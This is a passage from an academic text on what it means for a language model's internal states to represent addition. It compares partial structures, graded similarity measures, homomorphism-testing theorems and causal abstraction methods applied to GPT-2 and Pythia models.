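Lutz also objects that partial structures cannot record approximate values, which are different from missing ones. In a partial structure as Bueno and colleagues define it, an operation has either an exact value for given inputs or no value at all. Measurements rarely fit either case. Lutz's example is the intensity of light at a point, which a measurement typically narrows to a range. A partial structure would have to record either an exact intensity or a blank.

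Many heuristics also give approximate answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of its two paths estimates that the sum is near 92. Leaving that entry in the table blank would discard the estimate, and entering 92 would record it as an exact answer, which would be wrong.

Lutz (2011), in *Generalizing Empirical Adequacy II*, proposed an alternative that he first called vagueness sets and later approximation sets. An approximation set consists of ordinary structures, each of which is one way things could be, given the available information. For the toy table, it might contain the nine completed tables in which 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are each 6, 7 or 8. It can also reflect conditions that connect the cells. If the two sums have to be equal, three tables remain. The completions of any partial structure form an approximation set, but many approximation sets have no corresponding partial structure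 of the usual kind.

Carnier answers Lutz by redefining a partial operation so that each possible value for given inputs is settled as right, settled as wrong or left open. For example, 3 + 4 can have 6, 7 and 8 open and every other value ruled out. This is a good reply to the objection, but Carnier requires a completion to agree with the partial operation only where that operation has a definite value. A completion could therefore set 3 + 4 to 0 even though the partial operation had ruled out 0. The obvious repair is to require completions to respect the excluded values too. A completion would still always exist, because Carnier's definition never rules out every value for the same inputs.

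Either version fits a network of partial heuristics better than a table with blank entries does. Each heuristic rules out some answers, and the combined result is whatever all of them allow. For 36 + 59, the estimate "between 88 and 97" and the last digit 5 together allow only 95. The content of such an estimate can be imprecise but still determinate, since it is a single definite claim about the sum.

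Real neurons have no such sharp limits, however, and the ranges in their labels fit only loosely, so someone still has to decide which answers a neuron excludes.

Approximation sets don't solve the problem of wrong answers either. If a model answers 157 to 88 + 79, the set that contains only its answer excludes the correct one. Widening the set to every number within 10 of the answer would include 167, but the set would then specify the sum much less precisely than the model's output suggests. If the set is not widened, the correct table excludes 157 and 900 equally, though 157 is much closer to 167.

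French mentions that he and da Costa suggested in 1990 that the difference between two partial relations could be measured on a scale. He says supporters of the approach have not developed such a measure because they have not needed one, and he invites anyone interested to develop one.

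## Graded similarity and the point at which it stops picking out addition

A graded measure of similarity can score 157 as a better answer to 88 + 79 than 900 is. One wrong answer lowers the overall score slightly instead of ruling out a match. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used such measures for decades, some counting shared features and others comparing distances. But a score of 0.8 for addition is not enough to show that a network's states represent addition, because other operations may also score 0.8.

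### Counting shared features

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, describes each thing as a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of two things *a* and *b*, then the similarity of *a* to *b* is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B contains the features that both things have, A − B those that only *a* has, and B − A those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β determine how much each set counts. Tversky also gives a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

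S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α·f(A − B) + β·f(B − A)].

The weights allow one thing to be more similar to a second than the second is to the first. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. The formula gives this result if α is larger than β and China has more prominent features of its own than North Korea does.

Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, adapts the formula to scientific models. He divides features into attributes, which are a system's properties and patterns, and mechanisms, which produce them. Schelling's segregation model shares an attribute with Philadelphia, since both contain racially segregated clusters. But Philadelphians almost certainly don't all follow one simple rule about their neighbours, so the mechanisms differ. A language model that adds by heuristics could likewise give mostly the same answers as the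 column method while sharing almost none of its steps. Its similarity score would then depend on how much weight the formula gives to mechanisms.

The score also depends on how the features are divided. Suppose a network shares three features with addition: the last digit of its answer is always right, adding 0 changes nothing, and the order of the operands makes no difference. It lacks two others, because adding 1 to an operand does not always raise the answer by 1, and its answers have an upper limit. It also has a feature that addition lacks, a special response to identical operands. With equal weights, the ratio formula gives 3/6, or 0.5. But knowing a number's last digit is equivalent to knowing its remainders after division by 2 and by 5. Listing these remainders as separate features raises the score to 4/7, or about 0.57, although the network has not changed.

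Weisberg accepts that the list of features and their weights depend on context and on what scientists want from a model. He regards this as an advantage because scientists' goals change, but no one's goals fix the weights for an activation pattern.

It is also unclear when two things share a feature. In *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, Khosrowi considers three answers: the features are identical, quantitatively close enough, or similar enough. He argues that each faces significant problems. If shared features must be identical, for example, being close to the correct sum of 95 doesn't count in favor of Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of 92 for 36 + 59. If closeness is enough, we have to specify how close, and if similarity is enough, the definition is circular because it explains similarity by shared features and shared features by similarity.

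### Comparing distances

Neuroscientists often avoid lists of features by using representational similarity analysis. They present a set of items, record the activity that each one produces, and measure the distance between every two patterns of activity. They then compare these distances with the distances between the items themselves. If *d(i, j)* is the distance between the states for numbers *i* and *j*, and *D(i, j)* is the distance between the numbers, a simple score is

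r = the correlation between d(i, j) and D(i, j) over all pairs with i < j.

The score is 1 if the two sets of distances rise and fall together in exact proportion. Researchers can compare systems of different sizes without deciding which neuron corresponds to what. The method is a natural graded version of the structural view because it compares relations among states with relations among things. However, it considers only one kind of relation, the distance between two members of a set.

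Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied a related method to the numbers from 1 to 9 in four language models. They recorded activations for each number in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and other topics, giving nine points for each task. They then moved, rotated and uniformly scaled one task's points to fit another's as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.010 between tasks, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. The numbers therefore keep much the same arrangement from task to task, although nine points are a small sample.

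That comparison matches states with other states. To compare the states with numbers, Hu and colleagues looked at how similarity between activations changed with numerical distance and ratio. The states were largely spaced like points on a number line that gets more crowded as the numbers grow. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separated odd from even was nearly perpendicular (88.8 degrees) to the direction for size. In a score that compares these states with a plain number line, the separation of odd from even would count as a mismatch, even though the parities of the numbers being added determine the parity of their sum.

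### Ratings that mix numbers with numerals

The strings "100" and "200" differ by one digit, while "99" and "100" share no digits but are almost the same as quantities. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, used such differences to find out which kind of similarity language models follow. They asked six models released in 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

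The researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The numerical one is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log(x + ε) − log(y + ε)|),

where ε is a tiny constant that makes the formula work for 0. For larger numbers, this is almost exactly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, as are 400 and 800. The other measure, Levenshtein or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of digits that turns one string into the other.

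The researchers converted both distances into similarities and looked for the weighted sum that best predicted the ratings. The table gives the average share of the variation in the ratings that each measure explained (R²). In two of the three prompts, they wrapped the numbers in programming notation, "int()" for integers or "str()" for strings.

| Prompt | Both measures | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
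|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Marked as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Marked as strings | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Numerical distance and edit distance overlap, because numbers that are close in size often start with the same digits. For plain numbers, adding edit distance to numerical distance raised the share of variation explained by only about 0.12. The digits still had an influence when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, and that influence grew in an unfamiliar notation. For Llama-3.1-70b, numerical distance explained 0.78 of the variation in base 10 and edit distance explained 0.11, but in base 4 the figures were about 0.34 and 0.37.

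A model's ratings may be a poor guide to its internal states, just as Claude's explanation of how it added was. Marjieh and colleagues therefore trained two probes on activations in Llama-3.1-8b just before it gave a rating. The output of the numerical-distance probe correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The output of the edit-distance probe correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. So the same activations carry information about both distances. But the model was comparing two numbers at that point, so the probes do not show how it stores each number separately, or whether it uses this information.

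The digits do affect some decisions. The researchers told the models that they needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and could choose a test tube at 685 or 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On such three-digit questions, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47% and 0.41%.

If the content were whichever structure scored higher, it would usually be numbers rather than strings here. But the result would change when someone wrote the same numbers in base 4, and this rule would hide the influence of the digits where numbers narrowly won. The scores are better evidence that the ratings have two sources than that the states are about one of them.

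### Goodman's and Suárez's objections

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity explains very little until someone says which properties count. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he points out that if every class of things counts as a property, every pair of things has the same number of properties in common. If only three things exist, any two of them share exactly two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. With *n* things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties. By this count, the states for 88 and 89 are no more alike than the states for 88 and 3.

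Counting only important properties avoids this result, but importance varies with people's interests. At an airport, a spectator may group suitcases by colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. Goodman adds that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, we no longer need to mention similarity. For example, we can say that 17 and 27 both end in 7 instead of saying that they are similar in their last digit.

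Even when items lie on a single ordered scale, their order doesn't determine which are most similar. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D beside it or the C an octave higher. The same question arises for numbers in language models, because 17 is next to 18 on a line but is at the same point as 27 on the circle with period 10.

Frigg (2006), in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, finds a similar choice in the structure of physical things. The four hydrogen atoms of a methane molecule form a pyramid with triangular faces. We can treat its four corners as the objects and its edges as relations between them, or its six edges as the objects and their meeting points as relations. Nothing about the shape makes one description correct. The same problem arises for a network, where we can treat single neurons, whole activation patterns or positions on circles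 as the objects.

Suárez objects to the step from similarity to representation. In *Scientific Representation* (2003), he distinguishes the means of representation from its constituents. An engineer may use a graph's resemblance to a bridge as a means of learning about the bridge, but the resemblance isn't what makes the graph represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) sets out several of his reasons. People usually understand similarity as symmetric, but a bridge does not represent its graph. Everything is also similar to itself, but most things do not represent themselves. Tversky's weights can remove the symmetry, though each thing remains similar to itself. It is also hard to distinguish a wrong representation from no representation at all under a theory that requires similarity in the relevant respects.

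Lowering the required score only moves this last problem to the new threshold. Suppose a state represents addition whenever it scores at least 0.8. A network whose state scores 0.81 then misrepresents some sums, while one whose state scores 0.79 represents no sums and so can't misrepresent any, even though the two networks may behave almost identically.

The usual reply is to specify which respects and degrees of similarity matter. In the philosopher Ronald Giere's version, scientists do this when they propose that a model is similar to something in certain respects and for some purpose. Their claim can be false, so misrepresentation is possible, and it has a direction because they use the model to represent the thing, not the reverse. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the model then represents the thing mainly because of the scientists' intentions.

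Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, responds that most defenders of similarity never claimed it was sufficient for representation. They assumed that people also use the model to stand for something. In his view, similarity explains why this use succeeds, since it would otherwise be mysterious how anyone could learn about one thing by studying another. For activation patterns, though, something other than people's intentions has to determine which similarities matter.

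Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for similarity*, argue from experiments that the process of comparing things helps determine the respects in which people find them similar. By analogy, what later layers respond to could determine which similarities among a network's states matter. If they respond only to the position on the circle with period 10, then 17 and 27 are alike for those layers, whatever an outside observer thinks. Finding out what they respond to requires intervening on the network, because a table of distances between activations counts every difference equally, whether or not it affects later layers.

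### A high score without addition

Even when similarity is scored in a single respect with fixed weights, a high score does not show that a code preserves addition. Suppose a system stored each number *x* at position log *x* on a line, as a slide rule does. The numbers would be in perfect order, but adding two positions would give the position of the numbers' product rather than their sum.

A distance score can rank a code that does not preserve addition above one that preserves addition modulo 10 exactly. For the numbers from 1 to 9, the distances between logarithmic codes have a correlation of 0.85 with the ordinary distances, although adding two of these codes gives the code for the product of the numbers, not their sum. Positions on a circle with period 10 do preserve addition modulo 10, but distances counted in steps round the circle have a correlation of only 0.71 with the ordinary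 ones, because 1 and 9 are two steps apart instead of eight.

Using logarithmic distances for the numbers as well would raise the first score to 1, and it would still not show that the system adds. Distance concerns two numbers at a time, whereas addition relates three, so the score leaves open how the system combines its states. A system with logarithmic codes could still add by using the rule

log(x + y) = log(exp(log x) + exp(log y)),

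where log is the natural logarithm. Its states would be in the same places as before, and only the way it combined them would differ.

### How far a code is from adding

A more useful score measures the failure to preserve addition directly. If a function *f* assigns a position to each number, its defect for *x* and *y* is

f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y).

An exact homomorphism has a defect of 0 for every pair. If each number is coded by its base-10 logarithm, the defect for 500 and 500 is about −2.4, because the code for 1,000 is 3 and the two codes for 500 add up to about 5.4. That error is about 80% of the range of codes from 1 to 1,000. The defect grows in magnitude without limit as both numbers grow.

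The mathematician Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that a function with a bounded defect is close to an exactly additive one. For functions from the natural numbers to the real numbers, his theorem implies that if

|f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ for all x and y,

then there is exactly one number *c* such that |f(x) − cx| ≤ δ for all *x*.

The proof repeatedly doubles *x*. Taking *y* = *x* shows that f(2x)/2 differs from f(x) by at most δ/2, and the same step for 2*x* shows that f(4x)/4 differs from f(2x)/2 by at most δ/4. Further doubling gives values that converge to *cx*, and the total change is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. Only one value of *c* works, because lines with different slopes move arbitrarily far apart.

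The theorem is encouraging for codes that give rough sizes. Rounding every number to the nearest ten does not preserve addition, since 4 + 4 = 8, but 4 rounds to 0 and 8 rounds to 10. But the defect never exceeds 10, and the additive function that stays close to the code is *x* itself. A code can therefore be inexact everywhere except at multiples of ten and still be close to a single exact operation.

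However, the uniqueness depends on numbers of unlimited size. Between 0 and 300, the functions *x* and 1.03*x* never differ by more than 9, so a code with a tolerance of 10 could fit both. Extending the range does not solve this for a real network, because its activations are bounded. If *f* is bounded, its defect is too, and the only additive function that stays close to *f* for all numbers is the zero function. We therefore have to either compare over a finite range and accept some slack in *c*, or use modular arithmetic.

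### Testing sums at random

Remainders do wrap round, and here it makes sense to count failures instead of measuring their size. In 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed a test for programs that are supposed to compute a homomorphism. The tester picks two inputs at random, runs the program on each of them and on their sum, and checks whether

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

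Let δ now be the share of all pairs that fail. If δ is less than 2/9, some exact homomorphism *g* agrees with the program on at least 1 − 2δ of the inputs. For instance, a program that fails on 5% of pairs agrees with an exact homomorphism on at least 90% of the inputs.

The proof defines g(x) as the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all *y*. The values for *y* and *z* agree if the program passes the test on both (x + y, z) and (x + z, y), because the two pairs have the same sum. The values therefore disagree at most 2δ of the time, which is less than 4/9, and this is possible only if more than two thirds of all *y* give the same value. These majorities are large enough to force g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), so *g* preserves addition exactly. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the checks on *x* fail, so *f* and *g* differ on at most 2δ of the inputs.

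A rounding code shows that the limit of 2/9 cannot be higher. Take the numbers from 0 to 80 with addition modulo 81, and round each to the nearest multiple of 3. The test fails only when both numbers are 1 more than a multiple of 3, or both are 1 less, which happens for exactly 2/9 of pairs. The code therefore passes 78% of the checks, but no homomorphism matches it on more than a third of the numbers. Judged by the size of its errors, though, the code is very accurate, because it is never off by more than 1.

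Range heuristics resemble a code that rounds numbers, in that their answers can be close without being exact, whereas an error in the last digit is usually just a miss. A single score for "closeness to addition" therefore depends on whether it counts errors or measures their size. Size seems more relevant for a feature that estimates a sum near 92, but for a last-digit feature, being off by 1 may be no better than being off by 4.

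Another result concerns whole operation tables. A group is a set with an operation that, like addition modulo *n*, gives the same result however the terms are grouped, has one element that changes nothing, and gives every element an opposite. In 1992, Aleš Drápal showed that if two group tables on the same *n* elements differ in fewer than *n*²/9 cells, the groups are isomorphic, meaning that relabeling the elements turns one table into the other. For *n* = 100, this allows up to 1,111 differences in 10,000 cells.

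For operations in which order makes no difference, the voting argument extends the limit to 2/9 of the cells. If the tables differ in fewer cells than that, some homomorphism from one group to the other leaves more than 5/9 of the elements unchanged. A homomorphism that merged any elements would merge every element with at least one other, so it could leave at most half of them unchanged. This homomorphism therefore merges none, and the two groups have the same structure.

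But tables with the same structure can still be different operations. Suppose we swap the labels 17 and 42 in the table for addition modulo 100. The only cells that can change are those in the rows and columns for these numbers and those whose answer is 17 or 42. That is at most 600 of the 10,000 cells, so the two operations agree on at least 94% of pairs. A network could therefore be close enough to addition to have only one possible structure, even though a slightly different assignment of numbers to its states fits almost as well.

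### Why three quarters is enough

If the labels are fixed and the only rivals are exact homomorphisms, a simple argument shows how good a match has to be. Let *f* and *g* be two different homomorphisms on the same finite group, and let *E* be the set of elements on which they agree. If they agree on *x* and on *y*, then

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) = g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y),

so they also agree on *x + y*. They agree on opposites as well. Now take an element *a* on which they disagree and add it to every member of *E*. The results are all different from one another, and none is in *E*, because otherwise *f* and *g* would have to agree on *a*. So there are at least as many elements outside *E* as inside it, and two different homomorphisms agree on at most half of the group.

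A function *h* can therefore match at most one homomorphism on more than three quarters of the elements. If it matched two different homomorphisms *f* and *g* that often, it would disagree with each on less than a quarter. Then *f* and *g* would both agree with *h*, and so with each other, on more than half of the elements, which is impossible.

For example, the functions *x* and 6*x* both preserve addition of last digits (addition modulo 10). Multiplying by 6 keeps a digit's remainder after division by 5 and makes the result even, so the two functions agree on 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 but differ on every odd digit. For instance, 6 × 4 = 24 ends in 4, but 6 × 7 = 42 ends in 2. If a network only ever handled even digits, we would have no reason to prefer one interpretation to the other. But if a network's code matches *x* on eight of the ten digits, it can match 6*x* on at most seven.

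Matching a homomorphism on exactly three quarters of the inputs is not enough in general to single it out. Modulo 20, *x* and 11*x* agree on the ten even numbers and on no odd ones. A function that follows *x* on the even numbers and on five odd ones, and 11*x* on the other five, matches each on 15 out of 20. For some other groups, a smaller match is enough. Modulo 13, two different homomorphisms agree only on 0, so if a function matches one of them on eight of the thirteen remainders, no other homomorphism can match it as well.

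The same argument applies to the answers a model gives to pairs of numbers. Modulo 10, every homomorphism from pairs (*a*, *b*) to digits has the form *ca* + *db* for some fixed *c* and *d*. The pattern *a* + 6*b* gives the same last digit as *a* + *b* when *b* is even, which is half of all pairs. Subtraction agrees with addition only when *b* ends in 0 or 5, which is a fifth of pairs.

Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, so its last digit is right at least that often. If the last digits of the operands are evenly spread, no rival of the form *ca* + *db* can match its answers more than about 53% of the time. GPT-J gets only 23% of additions right in the same range. It may often get the last digit right in a wrong answer, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether its last-digit accuracy is above or below the threshold.

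### Rivals that are not homomorphisms

Blum, Luby, Rubinfeld and Drápal studied programs and tables, so using their results to choose between possible contents requires further assumptions, which a network may not satisfy. The random test assumes exact addition for both the inputs and the outputs, so that only the function between them can be wrong. This assumption suits a comparison of numerical prompts with numerical answers better than it suits a network's internal states, because a patchwork of heuristics may combine those states by rules that don't form a group.

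The threshold also gives every pair of digits equal weight. Suppose the second number is even in 90% of the sums a model encounters. Then *a* + *b* and *a* + 6*b* agree on 90% of those sums, and a model would need to match one of them on more than 95% to exclude the other. Numbers in ordinary text are not evenly distributed, so a model's accuracy on uniformly sampled prompts and its accuracy on the sums in its training data can support different conclusions.

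A more serious problem is that the argument excludes only rivals to addition that are themselves homomorphisms. If a model answers 157 to 88 + 79 instead of 167, the operation that gives 157 here and matches addition everywhere else fits its answers better than addition does. The function that lists every answer the model gives fits best, but if we interpreted the model as computing that function, none of its answers could count as mistakes.

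A defender of graded similarity must therefore limit the candidates before choosing the one with the highest score. If only exact homomorphisms are eligible, a model with a few wrong answers can be close to addition and to nothing else, and its wrong answers count as errors. But the defender needs something about the network, such as a mechanism that handles 88 + 79 the same way as the sums the network gets right, to justify that restriction, because the score does not.

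## Causal abstraction as a measure of how far a network implements addition

Causal abstraction tests whether a network contains a mechanism that adds. Researchers write addition as a small causal model, propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. Like measures of geometric similarity, this method gives a score, but the score depends on how the network uses its states as well as how they are arranged.

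### Swapping one partial sum for another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. It might add X and Y first and then add Z to the result. Written as a causal model, this hypothesis is

P = X + Y, O = P + Z,

where P is the partial sum and O is the output. Researchers then pick a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer, as the counterpart of P. This choice is called an alignment.

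The test needs two inputs, a base such as 4 + 2 + 8 and a source such as 3 + 9 + 6. In the causal model, P is 6 for the base and 12 for the source. Setting P to 12 while leaving Z at 8 makes the output 20. Researchers make the same change in the network by running it on the source, recording the activation of the part aligned with P, and pasting that activation into the network while it processes the base. If the network answers 20, it has behaved like the causal model. This procedure is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a causal model predicts the exact answer.

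For these two inputs, each hypothesis about the pasted activation predicts a different answer.

| What the activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 |
| X | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| X + Y | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| X + Z | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Y + Z | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 |

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps with the predicted result:

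IIA = (swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same output) / (all swaps).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA is ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. Swaps between different inputs are a stricter test, because a network can get every sum right without any part that behaves like P.

An answer of 20 still doesn't show that the network has added 3 and 9. If the pasted activation carries the two numbers separately, later layers can add both to 8 and get the same answer. Researchers therefore also need evidence that they can no longer swap X or Y alone.

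A partial sum may be spread over many neurons that also do other things. A method called distributed alignment search therefore looks for directions in activation space instead of whole neurons. During a swap,

new activation = base activation + D(source activation − base activation),

where D keeps only the component along the chosen directions. Everything at right angles to them keeps its base value. The search adjusts the directions until the network's answers match those of the causal model as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues also swapped activations along a few directions when they changed the starting month in Llama.

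A causal model is an exact abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the model's variables always gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the model. This closely resembles the condition for a homomorphism, with interventions in place of addition.

### How much error to allow

Real networks rarely meet this condition. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a causal model falls short by its worst error. For numerical outputs, this is

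d = the largest value of |translated result of the network − result of the causal model|

over all the interventions under consideration. If *d* is at most α, the model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α. Under this definition a single bad answer can determine the whole score. A network that answers 900 to 88 + 79 and gets every other sum right has a worst error of 733.

Beckers and colleagues also define less strict measures, such as the expected error and the probability of an error above a certain size, and they allow some interventions to count for more than others. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but nobody sets a room's temperature that way, so a good description of the room can ignore that case.

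Geiger and colleagues put these options into one general definition that leaves open how to measure the similarity of two results, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarize the similarities in one number. They give an example in which a model that adds only multiples of ten approximates ordinary addition. Rounding 14 and 18 down to the nearest ten gives 10 + 10 = 20, but their sum, 32, rounds down to 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, the error is 10 for 45% of pairs, so the average error is 4.5. The same model has a worst error of 10 and gives the correct rounded sum 55% of the time. How close it seems to ordinary addition therefore depends on which summary is used.

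Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each intervention by whether the network's answer exactly matches the causal model's, then averages the scores. If the causal model predicts 20, an answer of 19 counts as just as wrong as an answer of 200, so a feature that only estimates the size of a sum can score low even when its estimates are close. IIA doesn't specify which interventions to use, so the score can change if researchers use more small numbers or more even ones.

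Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the measure of distance, because one researcher may want accurate predictions of people's heights and another may not care about height at all. For a theory of content, this raises the same problem as Weisberg's feature weights.

### Partial sums in the middle layers of GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied interchange interventions to GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model. They fine-tuned it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it got all 1,000 possible problems right. The model picked its answer from a fixed set of labels, so its late layers did not have to prepare a numeral for output. It trained on 2,560 examples, more than twice the number of possible problems, so it could have memorized many answers instead of learning a general method.

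The researchers tested seven causal models, one for each quantity in the table above. For each model and layer, they searched the combined activations at all six prompt tokens (6 × 768 = 4,608 values) for 256 directions that could play the role of the intermediate variable. Using 64 or 128 directions gave similar results.

Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy, so the network seemed to represent the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the model for the complete sum still worked. In between, the scores changed gradually. The models for X + Y and for Z did better than the others but were only partly accurate. The researchers suggest that X + Y did better than the other pairs because GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

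The model for X + Y + Z had a perfect score at every layer, even layers where the network had apparently not added anything yet. Pasting in all the information about 3, 9 and 6 makes the network answer 18, whether or not it has already added them. A perfect score therefore isn't evidence that a layer contains the sum. The evidence that layer 11 contains it is that the researchers could no longer swap any smaller part of the calculation on its own there.

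Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a causal model that predicts the results of 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier researchers avoided the question by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked, but under that standard a single failed swap disqualifies a set.

### One causal model for some sums and another for others

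Pîslar and colleagues propose combining several causal models, each covering some of the inputs. For example, a combined model might describe the network as adding X and Y first if X is at most 3, Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and all three at once if X is larger. A trivial model covers any inputs that the informative models don't, and specifies only that the network somehow gets from the three numbers to their sum.

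This creates a trade-off between two measures. Faithfulness here means IIA, which counts only exact matches and so is stricter than the circuit scores from ablation. Strength is the share of inputs that an informative model covers:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

If the trivial model is used for every input, faithfulness is perfect but strength is zero. A single informative model used for every input gives full strength, but many of its predictions may be wrong.

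To choose the groups, the researchers tested every pair of inputs in both directions and scored the pair 0 if neither swap worked, 0.5 if one did and 1 if both did. An algorithm then ranked the inputs by their scores under each causal model and added them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's average score stayed above a chosen threshold. The algorithm assigned the largest group to its model and repeated the process with the remaining inputs. In a toy example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one model covered five inputs with a score of 0.45 and no model could cover the other three, so the strength was 5/8.

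For the sums, the researchers analysed layer 7 with faithfulness thresholds of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Combined models explained more inputs than single models at every threshold except 0.8, where the two did equally well.

They found the same pattern in layer 10 of a GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned on 64 logical formulas. Each formula joined two truth values with "and" or "or" and had up to three negations. In one comparison, no single model explained more than 50% of the formulas with perfect faithfulness, while a combined model explained 75%. In another, the combined model explained 88% and the single models less than half. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every model explained all the formulas.

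Part of this improvement is expected, because an algorithm that can choose among several models will usually cover more inputs than one model can. The algorithm also selected the groups using the same swaps that determined their scores, and it scored only swaps between inputs in the same group. Pîslar and colleagues therefore did not test what happens when the base belongs to one group and the source to another.

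The combined models still improve on a partial structure, which can leave a network's failures out of the comparison. Every input left to the trivial model lowers the strength score, so the score reflects how much the researchers have set aside.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. If so, a score of 70% need not mean that each state's content is imprecise. Layer 7 might represent exactly X + Y for 4 + 2 + 8 and all three numbers separately for 9 + 5 + 1. A structural theory would then have to assign contents to states separately for different kinds of input, because no single assignment would fit the whole layer.

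However, the middling scores might instead arise because the network is partway through combining X and Y at layer 7 for every sum, with some of the effect of each number passing through a shared partial sum and the rest through separate routes. Whether a swap worked would then depend on the particular pair of inputs. The combined models are some evidence against this, since failures scattered over all pairs would rarely leave large groups of inputs without any failures. But the inputs in a group chosen by the algorithm need not have anything in common. The conclusion would be much stronger if the groups followed a simple rule, such as X being at most 3, and the rule predicted which swaps would work for new inputs.

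It also matters whether the vehicle is the whole layer or a set of directions within it. The researchers found a separate set of directions for each causal model and kept those directions when they combined the models. So one set may carry X + Y for some inputs and nothing definite for the rest, while a different set carries Z. In that case, the content of the whole layer would vary with the input, but each set of directions could have at most one content.

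### Alignments that do the adding themselves

These results depend on restricting the alignment to straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, and under a few assumptions, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible output must result from some activation. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

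This could happen in a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activation, compute X + Y, and put the result in a separate coordinate, P. After a swap that sets P to 12 and leaves Z at 8, the map has to turn these coordinates back into an activation, and it can produce one that makes the network output 20. The network then passes the test for P = X + Y, even if it never adds X and Y before adding Z, because the map has done the addition, much as Cummins's interpreter did the multiplication for the adding machine.

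The problem resembles Newman's objection, but counting only relations with causal effects no longer helps, because when researchers intervene on the network, its answers change as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues also show that researchers can find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether, given two pairs of objects, the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer. With flexible non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, and the most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

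In another task, Pythia language models had to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Only the two larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps aligned the proposed algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, including long before the model could do the task.

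For one algorithm, however, which required the small network to store its first object unchanged, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to find the alignment, since other tests suggested that the network did retain the object. So the theorem guarantees that an alignment exists but not that a given search will find it.

The theorem does not apply if the maps must be linear. Linear maps also tracked learning fairly well in the larger Pythia model, coming close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. They can still handle circular number codes, because a circle lies in a plane. A linear map can isolate the plane of the period-10 circle and swap last digits, even though no single direction tracks the digit.

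But a linear map can miss information that is present in another form. The drop in the third layer of the small network disappeared with non-linear maps, so the information there may only have been harder to reach. Similarly, X may still be present as a separate number at layer 11 of GPT-2, even though the attempt to swap it alone failed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They favour linear maps where there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant features linearly, but they say they cannot formally justify the intuition that their results support this.

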